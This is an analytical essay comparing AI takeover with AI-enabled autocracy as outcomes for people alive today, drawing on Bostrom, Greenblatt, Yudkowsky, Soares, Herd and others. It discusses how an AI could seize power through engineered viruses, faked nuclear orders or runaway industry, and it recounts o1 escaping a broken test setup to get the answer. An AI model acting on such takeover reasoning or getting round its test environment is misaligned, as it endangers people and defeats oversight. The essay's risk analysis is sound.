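| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years, as good as now | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, as good as now, diminishing returns | 93% |
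| 1,400 years, as good as now, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, 3% discount rate | 72% |

Diminishing returns make surprisingly little difference, perhaps because the assumed curve is too gentle. Someone with these preferences would gamble on doubling their remaining years as long as the chance of dying was below 40%, which few people seem likely to do. The discount rate matters far more, because most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. At 3% a year, the tolerable risk falls by more than half unless quality of life also improves.

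People also differ in how much they stand to gain. An 80-year-old with eight years left gains life expectancy from a launch if the risk is below 99.4%, while a ten-year-old with seventy years left gains only if it is below 95%. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for a safer launch. *Prioritarians*, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, should usually want to launch earlier than someone who weighs everybody equally, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

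That could reverse if a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch, so giving them priority would favour waiting. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people find it plausible because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

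### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter on the paper objected that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is worth taking for the sake of 1,400-year lives, then by the same formula it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Most people would find this plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because it would leave 240 million people who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. The commenter concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad as the plan.

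Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equally good. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves the winners with far more life than the losers, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

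The plan and the gamble do differ in these ways, but the formula leaves the differences out. The commenter replied that the fuller models have the same problem, though with a smaller number. In the example with a nine-year wait, the equivalent plan kills 32% of people.

In his conclusion, Bostrom raises the tolerable risk further, saying that the tolerable chance of building misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100% because it might not kill everyone. This requires the survivors to gain enough years of life to make up for the years the dead lose. If misaligned AI systems killed half of all people, the survivors would need to live more than 80 further years on average just to match today's remaining life expectancy.

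### What living people care about

Several commenters objected that living people do not care only about their own years of life. Parents want their children to grow up and have happy lives, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, because the people who have them exist. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry it for hers.

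The wish that the world not end has no such counterpart. Bostrom accepted in reply that people have this wish, but he thought it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait before launch much longer. One commenter reworked the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the wait grows from nine years to about 22, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%. People would give up roughly 77 of their expected 774 years of life to halve the risk.

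In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom counts only people alive today and replaces what they want with a calculation of their well-being. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström says, they would be more likely to question your sanity than to answer 95%, or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

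He is angriest about the passage where Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He calls it a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that politicians might take literally.

Bostrom answered similar complaints from commenters. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. On consent, he pointed out that a patient can decide for himself and still want to know the odds, so analysing the trade-off does not settle who should choose. That is fair, but the surgery analogy makes consent look like an easier problem than it is. A patient who refuses an operation mainly affects himself, whereas eight billion people would share the outcome of a launch and none could opt out.

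### The missing autocrat

Bostrom's basic model has two outcomes, a long life or immediate death. One commenter argued that it leaves out a likely third, in which powerful people get AI to obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom mentions coups and totalitarian rule, but mainly as dangers of a badly designed pause. His formula assumes that life after a launch always has positive value, so it cannot represent an autocracy whose subjects would be better off dead.

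It is easy to add one. Let s be the chance that a launch leads to an autocracy in which people live for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. The condition for launching becomes

(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × 1,400 > 40,

or roughly x + 2s < 97%. Each percentage point of cruel autocracy counts as much as two points of extinction. If the chance of extinction were 50%, launching would stop being worthwhile once the chance of such an autocracy passed about 24%. The technology that makes a successful launch so attractive also lets a cruel ruler keep his victims alive for centuries.

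Long lives change the loss ratio under milder rulers too. If people in the good outcome would live for 1,400 years, each of them loses 1,400 years in an AI takeover that kills everyone. If an autocrat keeps the life-extending medicine for himself and everyone else ages as before, each of them loses 1,360 years, so on life-years alone the loss ratio is barely above 1. If he shares the medicine, and living without power makes life a tenth worse, each person loses the equivalent of 140 years and the ratio is 10. On these assumptions, whether he shares the medicine matters far more than how unpleasant powerlessness is.

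### Valuing the present without ignoring the future

The person who debated Greenblatt in 2023 cares more about the people alive now than about humanity as a species, but seems to mix the two measures. If AI arrived only in a hundred years, someone who counted only people alive today would score aligned and unaligned AI about the same, because nearly all of those people would be dead either way. This person scored them at 50% and 25%, so they still give some weight to people not yet born, though they said they hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

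Taken at face value, these numbers imply that someone with these values should accept up to a 59% chance of unaligned AI rather than wait a century for guaranteed aligned AI. Aligned AI guaranteed in a hundred years is worth 50%. They scored building AI tomorrow at 100% if it is aligned and 15% if not, so a 41% chance of alignment makes it worth the same, since 0.41 × 100% + 0.59 × 15% is about 50%. Someone who shared their low opinion of unaligned AI but cared only about the long-run future would accept hardly any extra risk to have aligned AI a century sooner.

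## Would living people be killed after an AI takeover?

The life-year sums above assumed that an AI takeover kills everyone. If it spared some people, AI takeover would look less bad compared with autocracy. In the example of the autocrat who shares his life-extending medicine, the average loss from AI takeover was 1,400 years, 10 times the loss from autocracy. If the AI systems killed only half the population and kept the rest in the same powerless comfort as the autocrat's subjects, the average loss would fall to 770 years, 5.5 times the loss from autocracy.

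Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that about half of living people would die if AI took over, and puts the chance of literal extinction, also conditional on takeover, at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and says moderate disagreement about the numbers should rarely change what anyone does. He wrote the notes to explain why he expected more deaths than someone else did, but others in the debate think his figures are far too low.

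His definition of death is broad. He would count a woman as dead if an AI system, without her informed consent, rewired her brain so that she approved of everything it did, or changed her wishes so much that she became a very different person. He counts *uploading* (scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer) as death only if the person would still object after thinking it over. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. Some of the people in his 50% could therefore be biologically alive with altered minds, although he thinks such outcomes are unlikely. He also notes that people could suffer fates as bad as death, which his figures leave out.

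### What could kill people

Greenblatt considers three causes of death: the AI's seizure of power, the industrial growth that follows, and a desire by the AI to kill or alter people as an end in itself.

An AI system only slightly more capable than humanity would be at risk from missiles, sabotage or a rival AI that people built to stop it. Killing people with an engineered virus would remove much of that danger. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and many rogue systems would make it more likely that one stood to gain from a pandemic. But a system that could wait might do better by building power gradually, since mass killing would provoke resistance and the system might need human allies for a while.

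Greenblatt takes some comfort from ordinary coups, which kill surprisingly few people. One reader of his notes objected that plotters spare people because they want subjects to rule, and an AI system wouldn't need any. Greenblatt replied that a government that lives off mineral wealth needs very few citizens either. Another reader answered that such a government still has to sell the minerals, and that a massacre could bring sanctions. This seems a serious weakness in the comparison, because an AI system with its own robots and factories wouldn't need trade, so sanctions wouldn't deter it.

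Another reader worried that an AI system could fake the orders to launch nuclear weapons, then rebuild with whatever robots survived. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a billion people directly and probably less than a quarter of humanity in total.

Industrial growth could kill people even if the AI systems had no hostile intent. Systems that wanted as much energy and material as possible would build factories very fast, and might boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for fuel. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the systems had some reason to prevent it.

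Training could give an AI a wish to harm people, because humans appear throughout the training data and the system might end up with strange preferences about them. Someone might also use the survivors as hostages. Greenblatt thinks both are unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the fate of the humans now alive.

### How the numbers fit together

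Most of Greenblatt's arithmetic concerns industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He also gives a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning the systems would use more than a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive. A large motive would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. The risk falls slightly further because some AI systems might not want fast growth. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

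The table shows how he divides the deaths among the causes.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large fraction of people | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| Seizure of power | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | 25% | 50% |

Greenblatt's estimates for the separate causes are roughly consistent with the totals. If the causes are independent and the wish to harm people kills about 7% of people in expectation, a given person survives all three with probability 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93, or about 49%. The three extinction figures combine to 22% or 23%, which Greenblatt rounds up.

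His guesses have changed several times. In a 2023 forum comment he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, lowered this to about a third after a bit more thought, and later cut it to 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction to 25%. If that last figure also refers to industrial growth alone, as the context suggests, the total chance of extinction would be nearly a third.

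### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt's 85% estimate is based on how few resources the AI systems would need to keep people alive. They could expand at full speed until they had enough factories to build shelters, move everyone inside, and then finish expanding. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At the rate he uses elsewhere, each year of delay loses one part in ten billion of their resources, so a month would lose less than one part in a hundred billion. Leaving the Earth intact would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Uploading everyone might take about a trillionth.

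The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in 2023. He estimated that killing everyone would gain the AI systems between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment, fictional characters, and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano could not think of a plausible account of AI psychology that made it near certain the systems would not care about people at all. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

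AI systems might keep people alive for what they could gain in trade, even without kindness. They might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. They might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. For example, people in some other part of reality who had kept control of their own AI might give up resources there if AI systems here spared us. In the later discussion, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that the systems would care enough by themselves to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for some other outcome. He accepted that the two estimates are correlated, because both depend on how common it is for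 powerful minds to care about weaker ones.

Even an AI system with a real motive to spare people might not do so. An impatient system might care a great deal about avoiding a month's delay. A system might also never act on such a small priority, just as large organisations neglect cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. And several AI systems in a race might each refuse to slow down, because a few days' head start could decide which system gets most of the available resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

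### Slight caring and a slight share

One reader objected that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about people with giving them a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Likewise, if sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy, a system that cares slightly about people will still take the galaxy if it cares more about what it could do there.

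Suppose an AI system counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Another reader described values of this kind on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. (Redwood is the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works.) By these values, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The AI would give up our solar system to avoid killing them, but not a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. It would give up the galaxy only if it valued each person at more than 12.5 stars.

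Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning how much that billionth could do. He was not assuming that AI systems value each extra galaxy less than the last. He agreed that a system concerned only with the final arrangement of all matter would not spare us. But he thought people aren't like that, since even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The first reader thought this described human habits and was a poor fit for AI systems trained by trial and error. Another thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human tendency to ignore scale, because that tendency would make it worse at many other things. Greenblatt claimed only that such preferences were plausible.

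His reply saves the argument, but it makes the small amount of resources needed less important. A billionth is small only to a system that judges a sacrifice as a share of its total resources, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely AI systems are to judge that way. The reader on Redwood's site put the chance that they would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. With 12% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a small motive to spare people exists and works falls from about 70% to about 10%, and industrial growth alone would probably kill almost everyone.

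This reader's reason resembles Hubinger's objection to Davidson that there would probably have been no takeover if alignment had gone well enough for the systems to care about people.

### The case that nearly everyone dies

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that a system indifferent to people would kill them even if it had no particular need to. It could burn the living world for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and cause the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build another. A commenter disputed this last point, arguing that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take only slightly more resources than keeping the humans fed. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than guarding them.

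Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the size of the solar system would not lead a superintelligence to leave us alone. He calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its solar collectors is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he would say no. We could not count on buying the sunlight either. Economists have shown that a rich country can gain by trading with a poor one that is worse at making everything, but this assumes that the poor country goes on existing. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

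Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that indifferent AI systems would kill everyone, but they disagree about whether the systems would be indifferent. Yudkowsky says his Arnault analogy is meant only to show that being rich is no reason to give money away, and that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared a little about humans would probably care in the wrong way. They compare it to people who want to preserve nature, most of whom would change some of it if they had enough power, for instance by wiping out the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked humans might change them too. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, decide that all animals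 count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, or hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s forever.

Under Greenblatt's definitions, the edited humans would be dead, but the people stuck with the morality of the 2020s would not. So some of the bad outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would leave people alive. But they don't expect any of these outcomes. They think AI systems probably won't come to value human freedom, and that if they did, they would probably stop once they began to reflect on themselves and modify their own minds.

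Soares is less certain about the details than the book's title suggests. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking* in October 2025, he agreed that superhuman AI would kill us all if people built it with anything like modern methods. But in the 2023 discussion he said he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo or on a computer made from an asteroid. He had given the matter little thought because he cared mainly about making the future of the universe wonderful. One commenter found this troubling because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. Soares suspected that most of them would change their minds on reflection. Anyone who uses the present-people measure should probably give less weight to his confidence about whether living people would be killed than to his confidence about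 the long run, which he has thought about most.

### Few deaths or nearly all

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over, an estimate much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. He thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on futures in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive.

Levin argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI system a reason to exterminate them. He thinks their defences would fail all at once, just as hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and an army protects its civilians until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. He adds that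 today's AI systems tend to defy people when they slip into a deluded or malicious character, so a rogue superintelligence might not calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing us.

The argument about resistance is weaker if AI systems gain control of armies and factories before the destruction starts, because people would then have little to fight with. The argument also depends on the systems being unable to move people into shelters.

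The 89% depends heavily on which cases count as takeovers. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures produce 89% only if none of the 63% are takeovers. The other cases total 37%, and if the 8% cases kill half of people on average, the expected share killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37. But AI systems could seize all power and kill hardly anyone. If a tenth of the 63% were takeovers of this kind, the expected share killed would fall to about 76%.

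### What evidence there is

All these numbers are guesses, since no AI takeover has happened that anyone could study. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer odds of an AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling". It also reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot make humanity lose control.

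As a rough comparison, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated in *AI Reference Classes* what share of species die out when a much more capable species appears, using cases such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. That is well below Greenblatt's 25% chance of human extinction, but a species can survive while most of its members die. The newcomers in these cases also needed air, water and a mild climate. If AI systems don't, they would have less reason to leave the Earth habitable.

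Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server that, because of a fault, had never started. The model got into the software running the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. He takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces systems that keep going after reaching a good-enough result, which would make rapid industrial growth after a takeover more likely. But the example shows persistence at a set task, not that o1 had any goal once the task was over.

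Researchers could also test the dispute about peaches and apples. They could ask AI systems to choose between protecting a small group of people and reaching some other goal, then make that goal a thousand or a million times larger and see whether the systems abandon the people. A system that kept protecting them would show the kind of caring that Greenblatt has in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be much reassured, because they too think that good behaviour in training reveals little. The test would also be run on systems that people still control, whereas the estimates concern systems whose training went so wrong that they seized power.

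## How living people would fare under an autocrat

An autocrat could harm people alive today by killing them while taking power, mistreating the survivors, or keeping for himself the wealth and medicine that AI produces. These harms can occur separately. A ruler who seized power without violence could still let everyone else age and die by withholding medicine, and one who fought a terrible war could later make the survivors rich.

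### Deaths on the way to power

Ordinary coups often kill nobody. Tom Davidson explains why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to shoot their comrades, so they mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters try to convince them that the struggle is already over by capturing the radio station and announcing that the generals support the coup. Sometimes they gather the senior officers and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the loyal soldiers don't know how many others are loyal too.

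Davidson expects a head of state with a robot army to use little force too. The leader would want people to keep seeing his rule as legitimate, so the robots would probably clear protesters off the streets without shooting them. He would jail anyone who flatly refused to cooperate.

That restraint could weaken. Davidson mentions that officers who had taken power in Ghana gave it back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. A ruler with obedient AI would feel much less of that pressure.

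The history of coups is also weak evidence of how a ruler would gain control of the rest of the world. Other countries might surrender to an overwhelming lead in technology, or they might fight, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would directly kill fewer than a billion people, which applies here as much as to an AI takeover. A one in ten chance of a war that killed a billion would mean 100 million expected deaths, or a little over 1% of people alive. Even if the war were certain, it would kill about an eighth of humanity, compared with the half that Greenblatt expects to die in an AI takeover.

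### What twentieth-century dictators did

The worst modern dictators deliberately killed millions of people and let millions more starve. *Hitler vs. Stalin* (Snyder 2011) estimates how many noncombatants Hitler's and Stalin's regimes each killed. *Mao's Great Famine* (Dikötter 2010) estimates the death toll of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. The table shows their figures.

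| Regime | Deliberate killing | Other deaths from hunger, camps and deportation |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | about 11 million | over 1 million |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | about 6 million | about 3 million |
| China, 1958–62 | at least 2.5 million | over 40 million |

Historians disagree about which column some deaths belong in. Snyder counts the starvation of more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine as deliberate killing, because Stalin's government took their food and stopped them from leaving. Others think Stalin caused the famine without intending it. If they are right, most of his victims belong in the last column. The Chinese total is also uncertain, and many estimates are nearer 30 million than Dikötter's 45 million.

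On Dikötter's figures, the Great Leap Forward killed about 7% of China's roughly 650 million people. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that 1.7 million of Cambodia's eight million people died in under four years, many by execution. A world ruler as deadly as the Khmer Rouge would kill about 1.7 billion people, less than half of Greenblatt's expected toll for AI takeover. These are the worst cases, and most dictators have killed a far smaller share of the people they ruled.

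### Whether the record carries over

All of these rulers needed people to grow food, fight and obey, but a ruler with loyal AI would not. In a 2026 online debate, Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it disagreed about how this would affect his behaviour. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over about a month and still disagreed when they published.

Herd thinks most suffering under dictators has come from incompetence, ignorance and greed. He cites a Soviet party chief who promised Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production, met the target by slaughtering so many animals that later production collapsed, and then killed himself. He also cites Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which eat insects as well as grain. Herd says famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. This fits China, where Dikötter's figures give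 a ratio of about 17 to 1, but not the Nazis, who killed mostly on purpose.

An honest AI adviser would have told Mao what would happen to the harvest, but it is less clear that this would have saved many people, because China went on exporting grain while its peasants starved. Accurate information helps a ruler's victims only if the ruler is unaware of their suffering and would care about it.

Herd's argument is stronger for cruelty driven by greed. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber, and a ruler with robots would have no use for forced labour. Herd makes the same argument about Russian serfdom, saying that nobles squeezed their serfs for money, sometimes to escape financial ruin, and rarely out of sadism. He says that everything he knows about this period comes from asking AI models. An autocrat could make all his subjects richer than past kings at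 little cost to himself.

But needing people also gives a ruler reasons to feed and educate them. The example that worries cousin_it is the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need. Herd answers that settlers wanted the Native Americans' land, and that a ruler with the resources of space wouldn't have to take anyone's. In reply, cousin_it says that such a ruler could easily spare territory for his favourite creatures, but doubts that we would be his favourites. The ruler might create new creatures, or keep some of us and discard the rest.

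The two agree more than this suggests. Herd himself says that such a ruler's treatment of his subjects would depend wholly on what he wanted, and that past rulers are therefore only weak evidence of how he would act. This weakens the comparison with the Khmer Rouge. A ruler with no economic reason to kill might kill far fewer people than they did, and one who wanted an empty planet could kill far more, because he would not need people to carry out his orders.

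### Whether secure power improves people

Herd's most unusual claim is that secure power would make most rulers better people. He thinks past rulers became cruel largely because they were afraid. A king who lost his throne could expect enemies to torture and kill him and his family, so he struck first. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. He could spend centuries thinking, hearing criticism and asking an honest adviser whether his critics were right. Herd thinks nearly everyone wishes other people more good than ill, and that this would be enough to make a ruler treat them well once generosity required almost no sacrifice.

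He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10% if one of the people most likely to gain control does so. By a good outcome he means roughly one that the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of. He stresses that he is very uncertain, and he would rather nobody built AI that obeys one person. He claims that one ruler would be less dangerous than giving everybody an AI system powerful enough to take over the world.

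A commenter doubted that comfort improves anyone, because people usually examine their lives when something has gone wrong, and the ruler could distract himself forever. The commenter imagined giving unlimited power to a three-year-old who never faced a difficulty unless he asked for one, and didn't expect him to grow into a good man. Herd's argument assumes that the ruler will seek moral advice at some point in his centuries of rule, but he might first ask his AI to alter his mind in some other way that left him never wanting such advice.

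The AI adviser might not be honest either. cousin_it says rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want a yes-man AI. Herd replies that a ruler would have to tell a superintelligence to flatter him and would remember having done so. But Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people who ask painful questions, and that this might lead them to give that order.

Even if Herd is right, his estimates are not about people alive today. He says he is mainly trying to predict where things would settle, and he allows that the transition could be rough and might last years, decades or centuries. A bad century hardly matters when counting the long-run future, but it could take up the rest of the lives of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. This would change if the ruler shared life-extending medicine early. If people then lived for 1,400 years, a rough half-century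 would take up less than 4% of their lives, and they would live to benefit from any later improvement in his rule.

### Whether he would share

Sharing could cost an autocrat very little. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and the ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would together have ten times today's world output. Herd thinks few people would give nothing, because even selfish people usually give a little to charity.

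This argument resembles the one that AI systems would spare us because doing so would take almost none of their resources, but it has better evidence, since we have seen how rich people behave. cousin_it draws the opposite conclusion from that evidence, because rich societies leave people homeless when they could easily house them. cousin_it takes this as an upper limit on how good people are by nature. If several autocrats shared the world and competed, cousin_it expects even the 1% spent on ordinary people to disappear, because the autocrats who spent least on them would win. Herd expects such a contest to be short and regards it as a reason to prefer a single ruler.

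Neither of them discusses whether the ruler would share medicine. He might have reasons to withhold it that don't apply to food or housing. Someone who lives for 1,400 years can hold a grudge for that long, and a ruler who remembered how people had resisted him might prefer subjects who had never lived under anyone else. But he would probably want his own family and friends to live, and once the treatment existed, copying it for everyone else might cost very little.

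### Who would seize power

Herd's argument starts from what most people are like, but Davidson expects those who take over the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) offers some support. Nai and Toros asked more than 1,800 scholars to rate the personalities of 157 leaders who stood in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, including 14 with autocratic tendencies. The autocrats scored lower than the other leaders on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

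The scholars knew the leaders' politics, though, and may have rated those they disliked more harshly. All 157 leaders had also stood for election, which a company executive with secretly loyal AI wouldn't need to do. Vladimir Putin was a partial exception to the average profile. According to a University of Amsterdam summary (2020), he scored relatively high on strategic planning, which would help someone take over the world.

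Studies of people outside politics find a similar pattern. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated that about 4.5% of people are psychopaths. In samples from certain professions, including managers and executives, the figure was 12.9%. Clever people can hide such traits, so tests like these may miss the ones who matter most. But psychopathy often comes with impulsiveness, which would make a long conspiracy harder to carry out.

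Even if few people are cruel, many rulers could be, if cruel people are much more likely than others to seize power. If one person in a hundred is dangerously cruel, and cruel people are 99 times as likely as others to seize power, half of all rulers will be cruel. If they are 11 times as likely, the share is 10%. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, so the top of his 1–10% range already allows for cruel people being at least 11 times as likely to end up in charge. Nobody knows whether the true figure is higher.

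Cruelty is one of three reasons MacAskill has given why a global dictator would be worse than the alternatives. The other two, which matter mostly for the long-run future, are that a dictator would end the public argument that produces moral progress and would leave nobody to trade with. A commenter on MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* questioned all three. On cruelty, the commenter thought that seizing the world with AI might take less scheming, less desire to dominate and more technical understanding than past coups did. The commenter therefore found it unclear whether such a ruler would have worse values than the average person, but thought he would very likely have worse values than an ideal person.

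This is plausible for an engineer who plants secret loyalties in an AI system, but less so for a head of state who orders a robot army to ignore the courts, since he would have reached office in the old way.

### Fates worse than death

An autocrat might keep people alive in order to hurt them. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) takes an optimistic view of this risk. CEV stands for *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what someone would want if they were wiser, knew all the facts and had no need to fight for power. The paper argues that dictators do most of their evil to stay in office, by buying off cronies and crushing rivals, and that Putin would have no reason to go on doing it if nobody could remove him. He might torture some personal enemies forever, but the paper argues that filling the universe with tortured copies of them would take a rare kind of fanaticism.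 It puts the chance that Putin's considered wishes would turn out fine at over 90%.

Several readers disagreed. One thought that many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, or want a group they are allowed to be cruel to. A religious zealot's ideal world might contain people burning in hell. This reader thought that Putin gaining control of superintelligence would be worse in expectation than extinction. Another reader suggested that someone who enjoys cruelty wants only the feeling, which a machine could supply without a victim, but was not sure enough of this to risk the world on it.

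Survey answers suggest that the wish to hurt people is fairly common. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a questionnaire on dark personality traits, and nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to go to hell with them. But agreeing with a statement has no consequences, and many of those who agreed probably had one hated person in mind.

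People alive today would be at risk from a cruel autocrat even if cruel people mostly care about what happens near them, because everyone now living would be near him. One critic of the Putin essay imagines a selfish dictator who keeps only a small bubble of activity around him, where everyone lives and dies at his whim, and that bubble could be the Earth.

An autocracy with enough victims could be worse for living people than everyone dying. Suppose that everyone lives equally long, that an ordinary year under the autocrat is worth nine-tenths of a good year, and that each year of a victim's life is bad enough to cancel out ten good years. The autocracy is then worse than everyone dying if more than 8.3% of people are victims. If a victim's year cancels out a hundred good years, the threshold is 0.9%, or about 70 million people. A few thousand tortured enemies would fall far below either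 threshold, but a persecuted religious or ethnic group might not.

The same calculation applies to a gamble in which either everyone is a victim or no one is. At ten to one, an 8.3% chance that everyone is a victim is enough to make the gamble worse than certain death for all, and that chance is within Herd's 1–10% range for very bad outcomes. The comparison is rough, because his very bad outcomes need not be this bad for everyone. But even someone who accepts his optimistic odds could think an autocracy worse than extinction for people alive today, if they consider extreme suffering bad enough.

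### People in other countries

Most people would be foreigners to the ruler. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States and about 17% in China, so even a Chinese autocrat who treated every Chinese citizen well would leave out five people in six. The present-people measure therefore depends mainly on how the autocrat treats foreigners.

Past rulers have often treated foreigners much worse than their own people. The overwhelming majority of the victims Snyder counts for Nazi Germany came from other countries, mostly in eastern Europe. Of the nearly six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered, fewer than 200,000 were German. Leopold II treated Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congo.

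According to cousin_it, Leopold's rule shows that abuse depends mostly on how much more power a ruler has than his subjects. Leopold answered to a parliament as Belgium's constitutional monarch but ruled the Congo absolutely. If that explains why he treated Belgians better, a world autocrat's own nation would lose its protection, because he would have as much power over them as over anyone. The Nazis are harder to explain this way, since they had nearly unchecked power over Germans too and still killed mostly foreigners. They acted on an ideology about race and territory, and having obedient AI would not make a ruler give up such an ideology.

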